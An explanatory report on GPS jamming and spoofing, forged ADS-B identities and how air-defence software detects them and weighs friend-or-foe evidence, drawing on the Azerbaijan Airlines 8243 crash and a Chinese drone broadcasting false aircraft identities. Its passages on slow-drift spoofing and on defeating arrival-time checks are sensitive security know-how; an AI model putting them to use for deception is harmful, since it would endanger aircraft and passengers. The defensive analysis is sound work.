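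Interference in the Gulf surged in 2026 with the war between Iran, the United States and Israel. The Texas laboratory put the number of ships with disrupted navigation in the Persian Gulf and the Gulf of Oman at about 1,000 in March. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens* gives roughly 1,100, while Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can't trust their navigation screens* refers to thousands within two weeks. Ships appeared to be at airports, far inland and on top of a nuclear power plant. RTÉ reported that more than 700 flights in Gulf corridors had experienced suspected spoofing by March.

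EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, ranks the airspace regions with the most interference. One seven-day ranking from 2026 listed 43 regions, with Ankara first and the Emirates second. The list also included Warsaw, Helsinki, Tallinn, Vilnius and Riga.

These counts don't all measure the same thing. Benoit Figuet, a researcher in Zurich, told ABC 17 News that GPS interference affects around 900 flights a day. The Baltic report's total alone averages just over 1,000 a day, so the two figures must differ in what they count or the period they cover. Most of the figures also combine jamming with spoofing, although the two cause different problems for an air-defence crew.

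Software can use EASA's method to tell jamming from spoofing. To find jamming, it looks for several aircraft in one area whose ADS-B messages carry poor ratings for position accuracy after a long period of good ones. To find spoofing, it looks for aircraft whose successive positions imply a physically impossible speed. The accuracy rating is little use for detecting spoofing, because a receiver that has accepted a consistent set of false signals may still rate its position as good. An air-defence crew could run both checks on its own ADS-B feed.

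### Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243

On 25 December 2024, an Azerbaijani airliner flying from Baku to Grozny in southern Russia met heavy GPS interference and was then damaged by a Russian air-defence missile. The crew flew it across the Caspian Sea with failed flight controls. It crashed near Aktau, Kazakhstan, and 38 of the 67 people aboard died.

According to the timeline in *Предварительный отчет по результатам расследования авиационного происшествия*, the preliminary accident report from Kazakhstan's Ministry of Transport, the pilots told controllers at 04:26 UTC that they had lost both GPS receivers. A notice to pilots had warned of possible satellite-navigation failures around Grozny since late November. At 04:37, seconds after the crew reported reaching about 4,000 m, an automatic voice warning instructed them to pull up to avoid terrain. Fourteen seconds later the flight recorder's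 clock jumped, and it ran 4 minutes 32 seconds ahead of the true time for the next hour and a half.

The loss of both receivers suggests jamming. The clock jump and the terrain warning suggest spoofing, which EASA says can cause time shifts and false terrain alerts. Judging by these symptoms, the aircraft probably encountered both jamming and spoofing.

The crew asked for radar guidance and abandoned two approaches. During the second, a controller told them that he could not see them on his display. When he asked for their distance, they answered 30 miles and added that the figure might be wrong without GPS. At 05:13:31, as they climbed away to return to Baku, the cockpit recorder picked up a bang, followed by another 25 seconds later. All three hydraulic systems lost pressure within those 25 seconds.

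Investigators later found that warhead fragments had caused the damage, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2025). Russian President Vladimir Putin acknowledged in October 2025 that two Russian air-defence missiles had exploded and struck the aircraft. Kazakhstan was still finalising its technical findings in March 2026 (Report, *Kazakhstan completes AZAL plane expert reviews, finalizing technical findings*, 2026).

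None of these accounts describes what the missile crew saw or why they fired, so we can't conclude from them that GPS interference caused the misidentification. Report's claim that Russian electronic warfare completely disabled the airliner's communications is overstated, because the ministry's transcript shows the pilots talking to controllers before and after the missiles exploded.

However, the interference removed evidence that could have protected the airliner. Its ADS-B data disappeared from the tracking site Flightradar24 at 04:25 and returned at 06:07, according to the user-written entry in Aviation Safety Network's *Unlawful Interference Embraer ERJ-190AR 4K-AZ65, Wednesday 25 December 2024*. The recorder's clock also became correct again at 06:07, which suggests that GPS reception had recovered. OPB's *Azerbaijani airliner with 67 people onboard crashes in Kazakhstan leaving 32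 survivors* (2024) reported that Flightradar24 blamed strong jamming for the aircraft's bad ADS-B data. Ukrainian drones were reportedly attacking Grozny that morning. If Russian forces were jamming GPS to stop the drones, they also deprived their own missile crews of one of the best ways to recognise an airliner.

Closing the airspace earlier would again have been the surest protection. Orda's *AZAL Plane Crash* translates a transcript in which controllers pass on a closure order, code-named "Carpet". The order apparently took effect at 05:15, about a minute and a half after the first bang.

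In the timeline, the controller said at 05:09 that his data showed the aircraft at 330 m, and the crew replied that their instruments showed 500 m. The controller was probably using height above the runway and the crew height above sea level, because the difference of 170 m is almost exactly the airport's elevation of 164 m. Cross-checking software that compared the two numbers without converting them would have mistaken the difference for interference and raised a false alarm.

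### How software can detect spoofing

It is simpler to group detection methods by what the software compares the GPS signal with. *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* and similar works group them by technique instead.

False signals are often stronger than genuine ones, or rise and fall together, and they may all come from one direction. A receiver with several antennas can measure that direction directly. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) instead uses signal strength at different antenna orientations.

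Software can check the GPS receiver's clock for sudden jumps, which are suspicious because the clock normally drifts at a fairly steady rate. The jump on flight 8243 was so large that comparing the receiver's time with any independent clock on board could have revealed it. Detecting subtler spoofing requires a much more accurate clock, because a timing error of a millionth of a second corresponds to 300 m of distance.

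An inertial navigation system estimates position by measuring acceleration and rotation and adding them up from a known starting point. It receives no radio signals, so nobody can spoof it by radio. *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) describes detectors that compare the inertial system's positions or accelerations with those from GPS.

For an illustration of the motion test, suppose that the inertial and GPS positions are 200 m apart. The typical error (standard deviation) is 30 m for the inertial position and 5 m for GPS. If the errors are independent, the typical gap between the two is √(30² + 5²), or about 30.4 m. The observed gap is therefore

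200 / √(30² + 5²) ≈ 6.6 standard deviations.

If the errors follow a normal distribution, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in ten billion checks. Real errors don't follow that distribution exactly, and a failing inertial sensor could produce the same gap. The alarm therefore means that the two sources disagree for some reason other than ordinary error, and spoofing is one possible cause.

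The software also needs a threshold for raising the alarm. A threshold of three standard deviations would detect a gap as small as 91 m, but ordinary error exceeds that in about 0.27% of checks. At one independent check per second, each aircraft would have roughly ten false alarms an hour. A threshold of five standard deviations almost eliminates false alarms but misses any gap below 152 m.

### Why a slow drift can pass the test

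Inertial errors grow with time. A good aircraft system may drift by about one nautical mile per hour, or roughly half a metre per second, so navigation software regularly uses GPS to correct it. An attacker can exploit this correction by moving the false GPS position away from the true one so slowly that the gap between the GPS and inertial positions is small enough to pass each check. The software then corrects the inertial position towards the false one, and the next check starts from there.

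The table shows what three references would detect if the false position moved at half a metre per second, assuming the same errors as before and a typical radar error of 50 m.

| What the software compares GPS with | Gap after 400 seconds (200 m off) | Gap after an hour (1,800 m off) |
|---|---|---|
| Inertial position, corrected to GPS every second | 0.02 standard deviations | 0.02 standard deviations |
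| Inertial position, uncorrected since the last trusted fix | About 1 | About 1 |
| Radar position | About 4 | About 36 |

The step-by-step check misses the same 200 m gap that stood out at 6.6 standard deviations. Leaving the inertial system uncorrected would help catch a faster drift, but not this one, because the system's own error grows as fast as the false offset. This weakness is known, and *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* (2025) cites earlier research on slow spoofing that avoids inertial checks.

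The radar works better because its error doesn't accumulate. EASA likewise advises pilots to check their position with navigation aids that don't use GPS, such as ground beacons. Radar is the natural choice for an air-defence crew because it measures the aircraft's position without relying on data from the aircraft. The crew's software usually has no access to the raw GPS signal or the inertial data aboard the aircraft, so it can use the other tests only if the aircraft sends the results.

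Radar also becomes less precise with distance. A bearing error of 0.1 degrees amounts to about 50 m at a range of 29 km but 175 m at 100 km, where a 200 m gap would no longer stand out. However, it usually takes a much larger displacement to split one aircraft into two tracks. Errors in the ship's own position are a greater problem, because the ship needs that position to compare its radar track with a GPS report. If the same spoofing has shifted the ship and the aircraft by the same amount, the radar track and the GPS report will agree but both will be wrong. The ship therefore needs a position that doesn't come from GPS, for example from radar bearings and distances to known points on the coast.

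### What learned detectors have achieved

A learned detector is trained on examples to recognize which combinations of these signs indicate spoofing. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2026) presents one for self-driving cars that targets slow, subtle attacks. On test data from the dataset used to develop it, this detector had the lowest false-alarm rate of the learned detectors compared. Another caught more of the spoofed data but took much longer to raise an alarm, and two others were quick but raised notably more false alarms.

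The detector did less well on other data. On a second dataset it confirmed 75% of the spoofing events and missed one, which implies there were only four. With so few events, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The detector processed a third dataset as one continuous sequence, which is how an air-defence crew would need it to run. It confirmed both events, but its false alarms and delays increased.

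*Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025) demonstrated its learned detector only on simulated data. *Meta-Learning Based Radio Frequency Fingerprinting for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025) reports that an earlier deep-learning detector, designed to cope with unfamiliar data, was only 44% accurate on one recording from TEXBAT, a public collection of spoofing attacks staged for testing. Random guessing would be about 50% accurate. None of these works tested a detector in an air-defence system, so they provide little reason to prefer a learned model to a simple comparison with radar.

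Even a low false-alarm rate can burden operators. If a detector checks each aircraft once a second and 1% of those checks give a false alarm, it produces 36 false alarms an hour per aircraft, or 720 for a group of 20. The 2026 detector for cars reduces this problem by requiring the signs of spoofing to persist before it confirms an event, but that rule also caused it to miss an event in the second dataset.

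Spoofing already sets off false "pull up" warnings in airline cockpits. Ron Hay, head of the international pilots' federation, told ABC 17 News that he feared pilots would become desensitised and lose trust in critical safety systems. Similarly, an air-defence crew that learned to dismiss spoofing alerts would go back to accepting each reported position without question.

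## How can an aircraft fake its identity, and how can software expose it?

An aircraft with a spoofed GPS receiver broadcasts a false position without its pilots knowing. False ADS-B data is also easy to send on purpose, because the messages carry no proof of who sent them.

### What an ADS-B message contains

The standard message lasts 120 millionths of a second. A short burst lets receivers synchronise, and 112 bits of data follow. Ying, Mazer and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting ADS-B Spoofing Attacks using Deep Neural Networks*, set out what they contain:

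| Bits | Content |
|---|---|
| 5 | Message format |
| 3 | Transponder's capability |
| 24 | Aircraft's address |
| 56 | Data, such as position and altitude, velocity or call sign |
| 24 | Parity check |

A unique 24-bit address identifies each aircraft, and about 16.8 million addresses are possible. The message doesn't include the aircraft's model or operator, so software has to look up the address in a database to label the track. The call sign is separate, and a pilot can enter a new one for every flight.

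The parity bits in a transponder's message only reveal errors in reception, and a forger can calculate correct ones. Pilots can't easily change the transponder's address, but engineers can reprogram it. *Classi-Fly* (Strohmeier, Lenders and colleagues, 2019) reports that even the US president's aircraft once appeared under the address of an aircraft that did not exist.

A digital signature would stop most forgeries, much as encryption does for IFF. But aircraft would have to send extra messages to carry the signature, and aviation authorities would have to distribute and protect keys for aircraft worldwide. Ngamboé, Marrocco and colleagues (2025) point out in *New Machine Learning Approaches for Intrusion Detection in ADS-B* that signatures would also fail without warning if somebody stole a key.

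### False names, false positions and ghosts

A real aircraft can broadcast its true position under another aircraft's identity. An enemy drone that does this may get closer before a crew becomes suspicious.

A real aircraft can also broadcast a false position, deliberately or because somebody has spoofed its GPS. Either way, the crew may see one aircraft as two tracks.

In the remaining case, there is no aircraft. A transmitter, usually on the ground, sends messages describing an invented flight. The resulting ghost track can waste a crew's time or even lead them to fire a missile at it.

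Ships' AIS broadcasts have the same weakness. A ship can broadcast another ship's identity or a false position, and fake broadcasts can make a nonexistent ship appear on charts. Ships move more slowly than aircraft, so a crew usually has more time to compare an AIS report with radar or send somebody to look.

### The Chinese drone that appeared as a Typhoon

In February 2026 Reuters reported that a Chinese military drone had repeatedly broadcast other aircraft's identities over the South China Sea. It had made at least 23 such flights since August 2025, according to the Taipei Times version of the report. Analysts identified it as a Wing Loong 2, a long-endurance drone similar to the American Reaper.

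On most flights the drone appeared as an Ilyushin-62 cargo plane belonging to Rada Airlines, a Belarusian company under US sanctions. It also appeared as a British Typhoon fighter, a North Korean airliner and a Gulfstream business jet. It often flew for hours in geometric patterns over areas that included submarine routes.

On 5 August the drone began one flight with the Typhoon's address, switched to three others within about 20 minutes, and landed using the Belarusian plane's address. On 18 November it was using the Belarusian address when the real Il-62 took off near Belarus for Tehran, so the same address appeared in two places at once.

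A faulty transponder would not explain the repeated changes well. Ian Petchenik of the tracking site Flightradar24 told Reuters that the pattern did not look like a programming mistake. China's defence ministry did not respond to questions.

The purpose is less clear. Some analysts thought China was testing decoys for an invasion of Taiwan. When laid over a map of Taiwan, the flight paths pass several military sites, which the security analyst Alexander Neill saw as evidence of a rehearsal. This evidence is fairly weak, because Taiwan has many military sites and long, looping paths would probably cross some of them by chance.

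The false identity was also easy to detect. The drone kept the call sign YILO4200, which an online flight tracker had already linked to the Wing Loong 2, so anyone who compared the call sign with the address could have noticed the contradiction. China's military drones usually transmit neither a call sign nor an address, so secrecy alone would have been a poor reason to broadcast a false identity.

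### Beijing's accusation against the United States

China had accused the US Air Force of the same tactic in 2020. Foreign ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin said American reconnaissance aircraft had impersonated other countries' civilian aircraft more than 100 times that year, as quoted in SCSPI's *Confirmed, US Surveillance Aircraft Masked as Malaysian Planes to Spy on China*. SCSPI is a Beijing think tank that monitors military activity in the South China Sea.

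The most detailed claim concerned flights on 8–10 September 2020. Taiwan English News' *Beijing accuses US Air Force of disguising spy plane missions* reported that an American aircraft's signal disappeared soon after take-off and that a supposed Malaysian airliner then appeared on a matching path. Lawfare described a second alleged case on 22 September, in which a US aircraft over the Yellow Sea used a Philippine airliner's code.

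Lawfare reported that the United States had not confirmed the accusation, and Liu reported in *US spy planes posing as airliners 'serious threat' in South China Sea* that Malaysia had not either.

SCSPI relied on openly available transponder records. When one signal stops and another starts on the same path, this suggests that both came from one aircraft, but a continuous radar track would be much better evidence. If the accusation is true, the tactic puts real airliners at risk, because a crew that expects spy planes to use Malaysian addresses has less reason to spare an aircraft that broadcasts one.

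### Checks on where the signal came from

Most checks test the transmitter's position, so they cannot detect a false identity. The table shows which kinds of deception each check can expose.

| Check | False identity | False position | Ghost track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar echo at the claimed position | No | Yes | Yes |
| Arrival times at several receivers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Doppler shift | No | Often | Often |
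| Transmitter characteristics | If recordings of the real aircraft exist | No | If recordings of the real aircraft exist |
| Flight behaviour | If it doesn't fit the claimed type | If the false path is implausible | If the false path is implausible |

Radar is the simplest check for an air-defence crew. If the radar could detect an aircraft at the claimed position but shows no echo there, the track may be a ghost. A real aircraft flying low beyond the horizon would also produce no echo. *SpoofTrackBench* (2025) describes a design that records which sensor produced each detection, so that its software can compare the broadcast path with the radar path.

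A crew can also query the transponder directly. Mode S, the civil system that ADS-B builds on, lets a ground station or ship query a single aircraft, as *dump1030* (2023) explains. As with IFF, the reply reveals the transponder's distance and bearing, which should match the position the aircraft broadcasts.

Receivers in different places can test a position without transmitting anything. Suppose that an aircraft claims to be 30 km from receiver A and 40 km from receiver B. Radio waves travel at about 300,000 km/s, so its message should reach A earlier by

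10 km ÷ 300,000 km/s ≈ 33 microseconds.

If the receivers measure a difference of only 5 microseconds, the transmitter is 1.5 km nearer to A than to B. The claimed and measured differences are 8.5 km apart. A clock error of a tenth of a microsecond would explain only 30 m of that gap, so the message almost certainly did not come from the claimed position.

Two receivers aren't enough to locate the signal's source, because many points are 1.5 km nearer to receiver A than to receiver B. Calculating a position takes at least four receivers, according to *On the Security of the Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast Protocol* (2013), and even then receivers on the ground estimate height poorly.

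Repeating the measurement can help distinguish a ghost from a real aircraft reporting the wrong position. The difference stays at 5 microseconds if the messages come from a stationary transmitter, even as the supposed aircraft moves across the screen, but it normally changes if they come from a real aircraft in flight.

This check is hard to use from a single ship. Two antennas at opposite ends of a 170 m cruiser would receive a message at most 0.6 microseconds apart, which leaves little to measure. The crew needs receivers on other ships or on land, with synchronised clocks and known positions. Ships normally get their time and position from GPS, so GPS spoofing could make an airliner that is broadcasting correct data fail the check. Aireon, a company that collects ADS-B messages by satellite, says it can instead calculate an aircraft's position from timing measurements on its satellites.

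Checking arrival times won't expose every attacker. *On Perception and Reality in Wireless Air Traffic Communications Security* (2016) warns that a well-synchronised attacker could manipulate these times, and *DAE* (2021) cites an experiment in which several transmitters did this. Such an attack takes much more effort than sending false messages from one place.

*Trust the Crowd* (Jansen, Niu and colleagues, 2021) describes software that detects forged ADS-B messages without precise timing. The software learns which of a network's receivers normally pick up aircraft in each 10 km square of European airspace. If an aircraft reports a position in a square that five receivers cover, but only one picks up the message, the software flags the message as suspicious. It detected more than 95% of simulated ADS-B forgeries where at least three receivers supplying genuine data covered the area.

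Software can use Doppler shift to check an aircraft's motion instead of its position. An aircraft flying towards a receiver at 250 m/s raises the frequency of its 1,090 MHz signal by about 908 Hz. But transmitters aren't perfectly tuned, and Ying and colleagues simulated tuning errors of up to 10,000 Hz, which would hide the shift. The tuning error affects all receivers equally, so comparing the frequencies measured at two receivers removes it. Those frequencies should differ by about 1,800 Hz if the aircraft is flying at that speed directly from one receiver to the other, and should be the same if the transmitter is stationary.

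### Checks on the name

The Wing Loong 2 would have passed all of these tests if it broadcast its true position. At the position in the earlier example, the software would calculate a difference of 33 microseconds and measure the same, and radar would show an echo at the broadcast position. A tool that then marked the broadcast as "verified" would make the false name more convincing, even though it had verified only the position.

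A database check wouldn't have helped much either. Jansen and colleagues' software checks whether an address belongs to a registered aircraft, but the Belarusian Il-62 is a real aircraft with a real address.

Two simple comparisons would have flagged the drone's strangest flights as suspicious. In August, radar would have shown one continuous track while the transmitted address kept changing, and there is no reason for that on an ordinary flight. In November, software with access to worldwide tracking data could have found the same address in use both near Belarus and over the South China Sea. The second comparison works only if the real aircraft is transmitting at the same time, and it can't establish by itself which of the two is genuine.

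Software could also compare an aircraft's speed on radar, after allowing for wind, with the normal range for the claimed type. A Wing Loong 2 drone reaches about 370 km/h, while an Il-62 normally cruises at more than 800 km/h. An Il-62 slows to the drone's speed around take-off and landing, but it doesn't fly that slowly for hours.

The test would have been much weaker on 15 February 2026, when the drone appeared as a Pilatus PC-12, a small turboprop that can comfortably fly at the drone's speed. A fighter can also follow an airway at an airliner's speed and height, and the RC-135W reconnaissance jets in some of the American cases cruise much like airliners. But the disguise restricts an attacker, because a fighter that dives or approaches at low level stops looking like an airliner.

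Strohmeier and colleagues, some of whom work for the Swiss armed forces' research agency, trained software to recognise an aircraft's category from its movements. They used 182,325 flights by 6,014 aircraft in eight categories, including airliners, fighters and tankers. The software relied on features such as speed, acceleration, altitude and flight duration, which are harder for a pilot to change than the aircraft's transponder address.

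The software chose the right category for 88% of aircraft when it had 50 flights by each one. Its accuracy fell to 61% when there was no minimum number of flights. An air-defence crew may have only part of one flight, and software cannot connect the flights of an aircraft that keeps changing its address. The data also contained only 6,918 fighter flights, so at most 138 of the 921 fighters could have had 50 flights each. The 88% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well the software would recognise a fighter in its first few minutes on radar.

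Software may also be able to recognise the transmitter. Small manufacturing differences affect the signal, so two transponders sending the same message produce slightly different radio waves. Ying and colleagues trained a neural network on recordings from 238 aircraft, and it correctly identified the sender of 96.66% of messages without using the address in the message. If the sender it identifies doesn't match that address, the aircraft may be using a false one.

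This is the most direct test of a false identity, but it needs earlier recordings of the real aircraft. A ship in the South China Sea would need a recording of the Belarusian Il-62's transponder, preferably from a similar receiver. The result may also be too optimistic. The team recorded on one rooftop over two consecutive days and split the messages into training and test sets. If messages from the same flight were in both sets, the network could have learned that flight's Doppler shift as well as the transponder's characteristics.

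An error rate of 3.34% per message is also high, because twenty aircraft that each send two messages a second would produce more than one wrong identification every second. Software could combine many messages before raising an alarm, but this helps less if the same two transponders are always hard to tell apart. *Integrated sensing, communications, and identification for low-altitude economy* (2026) notes that an aircraft can also defeat the test by switching off its transponder.

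### What learned detectors have been tested on

Other learned detectors look for implausible messages. Ngamboé and colleagues used flight data from OpenSky, a network of volunteers' receivers, and altered some of it by raising the reported altitude by 82 feet, the speed by 1.9 knots or the heading by one degree with each successive message. Their best detector raised a false alarm on 1.2% of genuine data and had an F1-score of 98.9%. The F1-score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

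They also tried an attack that was missing from the training data, in which an aircraft suddenly appeared to stop in mid-air. The F1-score fell to 91.0% and the false-alarm rate tripled to 3.6%. A simple speed check would catch an airliner that does this, so it should be among the easiest forgeries to detect.

The detector is also slow. It took 7.26 seconds to reach a result, about 15% of the 49 seconds available before launch in the earlier example of a low-flying missile. A faster version took 2.1 seconds but scored only 94.3%. Both versions examined 50 successive records at a time. OpenSky's records were ten seconds apart, so a full sequence would cover more than eight minutes.

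The simulated attacks were also easier to detect than a careful forgery because each changed only one value. When the altitude rose by 82 feet per message, the reported rate of climb did not change to match. A short program could compare the altitude gained over five messages with the reported climb and find a gap of more than 100 m. A forger who invents a whole flight can make the values agree. The experiment did not test this kind of forgery or a false identity.

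Ying and colleagues tested a different detector on real radio signals. It caught 99.34% of false messages and wrongly flagged 0.43% of genuine ones. But when they trained it only on invented aircraft, it caught 21.8% of genuine messages that their equipment had resent and 0.3% of replayed signal recordings. They concluded that it did not generalise to unknown attacks.

The genuine messages in that experiment came from aircraft outdoors, while the team sent the false ones from its own transmitter, over a cable or in a shielded chamber. The detector may partly have learned to recognise that equipment and those surroundings, which an enemy would not use.

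Researchers still mostly test detection software on attacks they make themselves. *Authentic and Modified ADS-B Flight Data of Major Philippine Domestic Routes* (Bañados, 2026), published in June, provides a dataset of genuine flights and altered copies. The Wing Loong 2 flights could provide a more realistic test, because a military aircraft actually broadcast those false identities. However, tracking sites usually keep the decoded messages and not the raw signal, so the flights would be better for testing checks on an aircraft's behaviour than checks on its transmitter.

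Test sets also contain far more attacks than a crew would normally encounter. If one aircraft in 1,000 were false, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1.2% would flag about 12 genuine aircraft for each false one. A crew could not safely treat the detector's alarm as evidence that an aircraft is hostile.

### How much weight a crew should give ADS-B

Armed forces rarely publish how much weight their crews give ADS-B. The analysts who spoke to Reuters thought the drone's false codes were unlikely to fully deceive military radars but could waste time in a conflict. *Cryptographic Authentication of Navigation Protocols* contrasts civil Mode S, which has no protection against impersonation, with the encrypted IFF that American and allied aircraft use. A correct encrypted reply therefore deserves much more weight than an ADS-B address.

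But an airliner's civil transponder and ADS-B broadcast may be the only electronic evidence that it is civilian, so a crew that ignored these signals because they might be forged would endanger airliners. Flight 752's broadcast was genuine, and the Iranian missile crew needed that information.

A crew can reasonably treat the broadcast as a claim to check against radar, the flight plan and civil air traffic control. Software should report the result of each check separately. An operator would learn far more about the Wing Loong 2 from "Position confirmed by radar, identity unconfirmed, speed too low for an Il-62" than from a single green label.

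## How does software weigh conflicting evidence of friend or foe?

A crew can consider the result of each check when there is one unidentified contact on the screen, but with thirty contacts and less than a minute, it needs software to combine the results. The software first works out which reports belong to the same object, then estimates how that object is moving, and then weighs the evidence about whose it is. A mistake in the first step can ruin the last by attaching good evidence to the wrong aircraft, which is worse than having no evidence.

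### Matching reports to tracks

Each radar sweep produces plots, which *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Situation Awareness for AEW&C Operators* (Bung Tidblom and Jansson, 2021) describes as small dots that show a target's position. To extend a track, the software predicts where the object should be by the next sweep and looks for a plot nearby.

When aircraft fly close together, the nearest plot may belong to a different one. Suppose that the software expects aircraft A at 0 km and aircraft B at 2 km along a line, and that new reports arrive from 1.2 km and 3 km. The first report is closer to B. But if B takes it, the second report has to belong to A, which is 3 km away from it. The software should therefore compare whole sets of matches. If the errors follow a normal distribution and are equally large for both aircraft, the likeliest set has the smallest sum of squared distances:

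- first report to B, second to A: 0.8² + 3² = 9.64
- first report to A, second to B: 1.2² + 1² = 2.44

The second set fits much better. If the first report was a friendly IFF reply, A is the friend, although a program that chose the nearest track would have assigned the reply to B.

### Estimating motion

Most tracking software estimates motion with a Kalman filter or something similar. The filter predicts the object's position from its last known speed and course, then moves that prediction part of the way towards the new measurement. How far it moves depends on which of the two is more precise. If the prediction has a typical error of 100 m and the radar has one of 50 m, the filter moves

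100² / (100² + 50²) = 80%

of the way to the radar's position. The result has a typical error of about 45 m, slightly better than the radar alone. Over several sweeps, the filter also builds up an estimate of speed, course and climb, which later steps use as evidence of what the object is.

The 45 m figure is correct only if the filter's assumptions are correct. *Classification of Uncertainty Sources for Reliable Bayesian Estimation* warns that users may trust a filter's stated uncertainty when it is wrong. For example, if a filter assumes steady flight, its position estimate lags behind a jet in a hard turn, but it still reports a small error. The software may then reject correct reports of the jet's position because they are too far from the filter's estimate.

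### When two tracks cross

If two aircraft pass very close to each other, the software may not be able to tell afterwards which is which. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (Farrell, 2022) describes two common ways of dealing with this. Some systems relabel both tracks as unknown, which discards what the crew had learned. Others leave the labels alone, with an even chance that they are swapped.

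Farrell, of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, proposes keeping both possibilities open when two tracks cross and the software can't tell which is which. If one track was 90% likely to be an enemy and the other 10%, each becomes 50% likely after they cross. The software also records that the two tracks are linked, so new evidence about one can change the identity assigned to the other. In his example, one aircraft is an enemy and the other is civilian, so once a sensor recognises the civilian aircraft, the other must be the enemy.

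This deduction is only as certain as the earlier identities. With the figures of 90% and 10%, recognising one aircraft as civilian makes the other

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

likely to be an enemy. The first term covers the case in which the civilian is the aircraft that had looked civilian before, and the second covers the case in which it is the other one. An 18% chance of shooting down a harmless aircraft is far too high for most situations, so the software should show this number and not just the conclusion.

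Farrell also describes how software can join a new track to an older one that the radar had lost. The new track then carries the older one's history, including where the aircraft came from. This could have helped the crew of the Gettysburg, who may have had only very short histories for the returning jets.

### Bayes' rule with numbers

Bayes' rule sets out how far a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds:

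new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the evidence occurs with hostile aircraft than with friendly ones. Each further piece of evidence multiplies the odds that the aircraft is hostile by its own likelihood ratio.

Take an invented contact. Before looking at it closely, the crew expects one hostile aircraft for every 50 friendly ones, so the prior odds are 1 to 50. The contact does not answer an IFF query. A hostile aircraft never answers, while friendly transponders fail 5% of the time, so silence is 20 times likelier from a hostile. The contact is also heading for the ship, which is three times likelier from a hostile. The odds are then

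1/50 × 20 × 3 = 1.2,

or 1.2 to 1, which is a probability of 1.2 / 2.2, or about 55%.

Out of 5,100 contacts, 100 are hostile and 5,000 are friendly. All 100 hostile aircraft and 250 of the friendly ones are silent. If 60% of the silent hostile aircraft and 20% of the silent friendly ones are heading for the ship, that leaves 60 hostile and 50 friendly. About 55% of these aircraft are hostile, a much lower figure than many people would guess, so a crew that fired at all of them would be wrong nearly half the time.

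The prior odds matter as much as the evidence. If the prior odds of hostile to friendly are 1 to 5, the same evidence gives a 92% probability that the aircraft is hostile. If they are 1 to 4,000, the ratio that the Defense Science Board gave for Iraq in 2003, the probability is 1.5%. No evidence can change a prior of zero. Observers on the Gettysburg in effect gave friends a prior of zero when they thought that every friendly aircraft had landed.

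The likelihood ratios also depend on the situation. A course towards the ship at noon is reasonable evidence of an attack, but if strike aircraft are returning to a carrier beside the ship, nearly every friendly jet will be on that course. The ratio then drops from 3 to about 1, and the contact is 29% likely to be hostile.

### When the IFF equipment is failing

Now suppose that the crew knows its IFF equipment is missing 60% of friends. Silence is then only 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7, times likelier from a hostile. The odds become

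1/50 × 1.7 × 3 ≈ 0.1,

and the probability falls from 55% to about 9%. The contact has not changed at all. The Gettysburg's crew faced this problem without knowing it.

Usually the software can only suspect a fault. It can then average the two miss rates, weighted by how likely the fault is.

| Chance that IFF is faulty | Chance that a friend is silent | Likelihood ratio | Contact is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
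| 0% | 5% | 20 | 55% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 9.5 | 36% |
| 50% | 32.5% | 3.1 | 16% |
| 100% | 60% | 1.7 | 9% |

Even a 10% chance that the equipment is faulty makes a large difference. The software can test for a fault by querying aircraft already confirmed as friendly. Suppose the initial chance of a fault is 1%, and two of three friendly jets don't reply. This result is about 61 times more likely with faulty equipment than with working equipment, so the chance of a fault rises to 38%. The probability that the unknown contact is hostile then drops from 52% to 19%, without any new data on the contact itself.

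Discounting the IFF also makes a crew with broken IFF slower to recognise an attack, because a real missile on the same course would get the same 9%. The crew needs other evidence in addition to the lower number.

Air-defence software can already make this kind of adjustment. Bodenmüller's *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* (2018) describes an Airbus system that follows a NATO standard for combining identification data. The system keeps separate probability tables for special circumstances, such as a jammed radar. But if neither the crew nor the software has detected the problem, it will use the table for equipment that is working normally. Alarms from the spoofing detectors in the previous two sections should likewise reduce the weight of any report that depends on GPS.

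### Counting one failure twice

Suppose that the ship's IFF is healthy again and the contact is still silent. The ship labels the track "suspect" and shares it over Link 16. A second ship adopts the label and sends it back in its own report. If the first ship's software treats this as fresh evidence, it multiplies by 20 again:

1/50 × 20 × 20 × 3 = 24

The contact is now about 96% likely to be hostile, on the strength of a single missing reply.

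Software can easily count the same evidence twice, because Link 16 passes on a final identity without the reasons for it. Bodenmüller points out that the receiving crew can't tell what the assessment was based on, and he prefers that units exchange the likelihoods from each source. The software can then label each piece of evidence with its sensor and time, and discard duplicates.

Even after copies are removed, the remaining measurements may share a cause. If the second ship sends its own query and also gets no reply, that is a separate measurement, but the same dead transponder may explain both failures. The second query helps to rule out a fault in the first ship's equipment, but not in the jet's. Similarly, a jet that has lost electrical power may answer neither IFF nor the radio, so its two silences should count for little more than one.

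Stroscher and Schneider's *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities* (2000) states that likelihoods can be multiplied only if the sources are conditionally independent, meaning that, for an aircraft of a given identity, an error by one source does not make an error by another more likely. The contents list of the 2009 edition of the NATO standard, *Identification Data Combining Process*, includes a chapter on what to do when sources depend on each other.

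### When the right answer is "unknown"

In the process Bodenmüller describes, the software turns the probabilities into a label using a loss table, which sets out how bad each mistake would be. For each possible label, it multiplies the loss from each mistake by the probability of that mistake and adds the results. It then recommends the label with the lowest expected loss, which may be "unknown".

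For a simple invented table, let a correct label cost 0, a wrong one 100, and "unknown" 20, because it delays the decision. The three versions of the silent contact then have these expected losses:

| Label | Faulty IFF recognised (9% hostile) | IFF assumed healthy (55%) | Missing reply counted twice (96%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | **9** | 55 | 96 |
| Unknown | 20 | **20** | 20 |
| Hostile | 91 | 45 | **4** |

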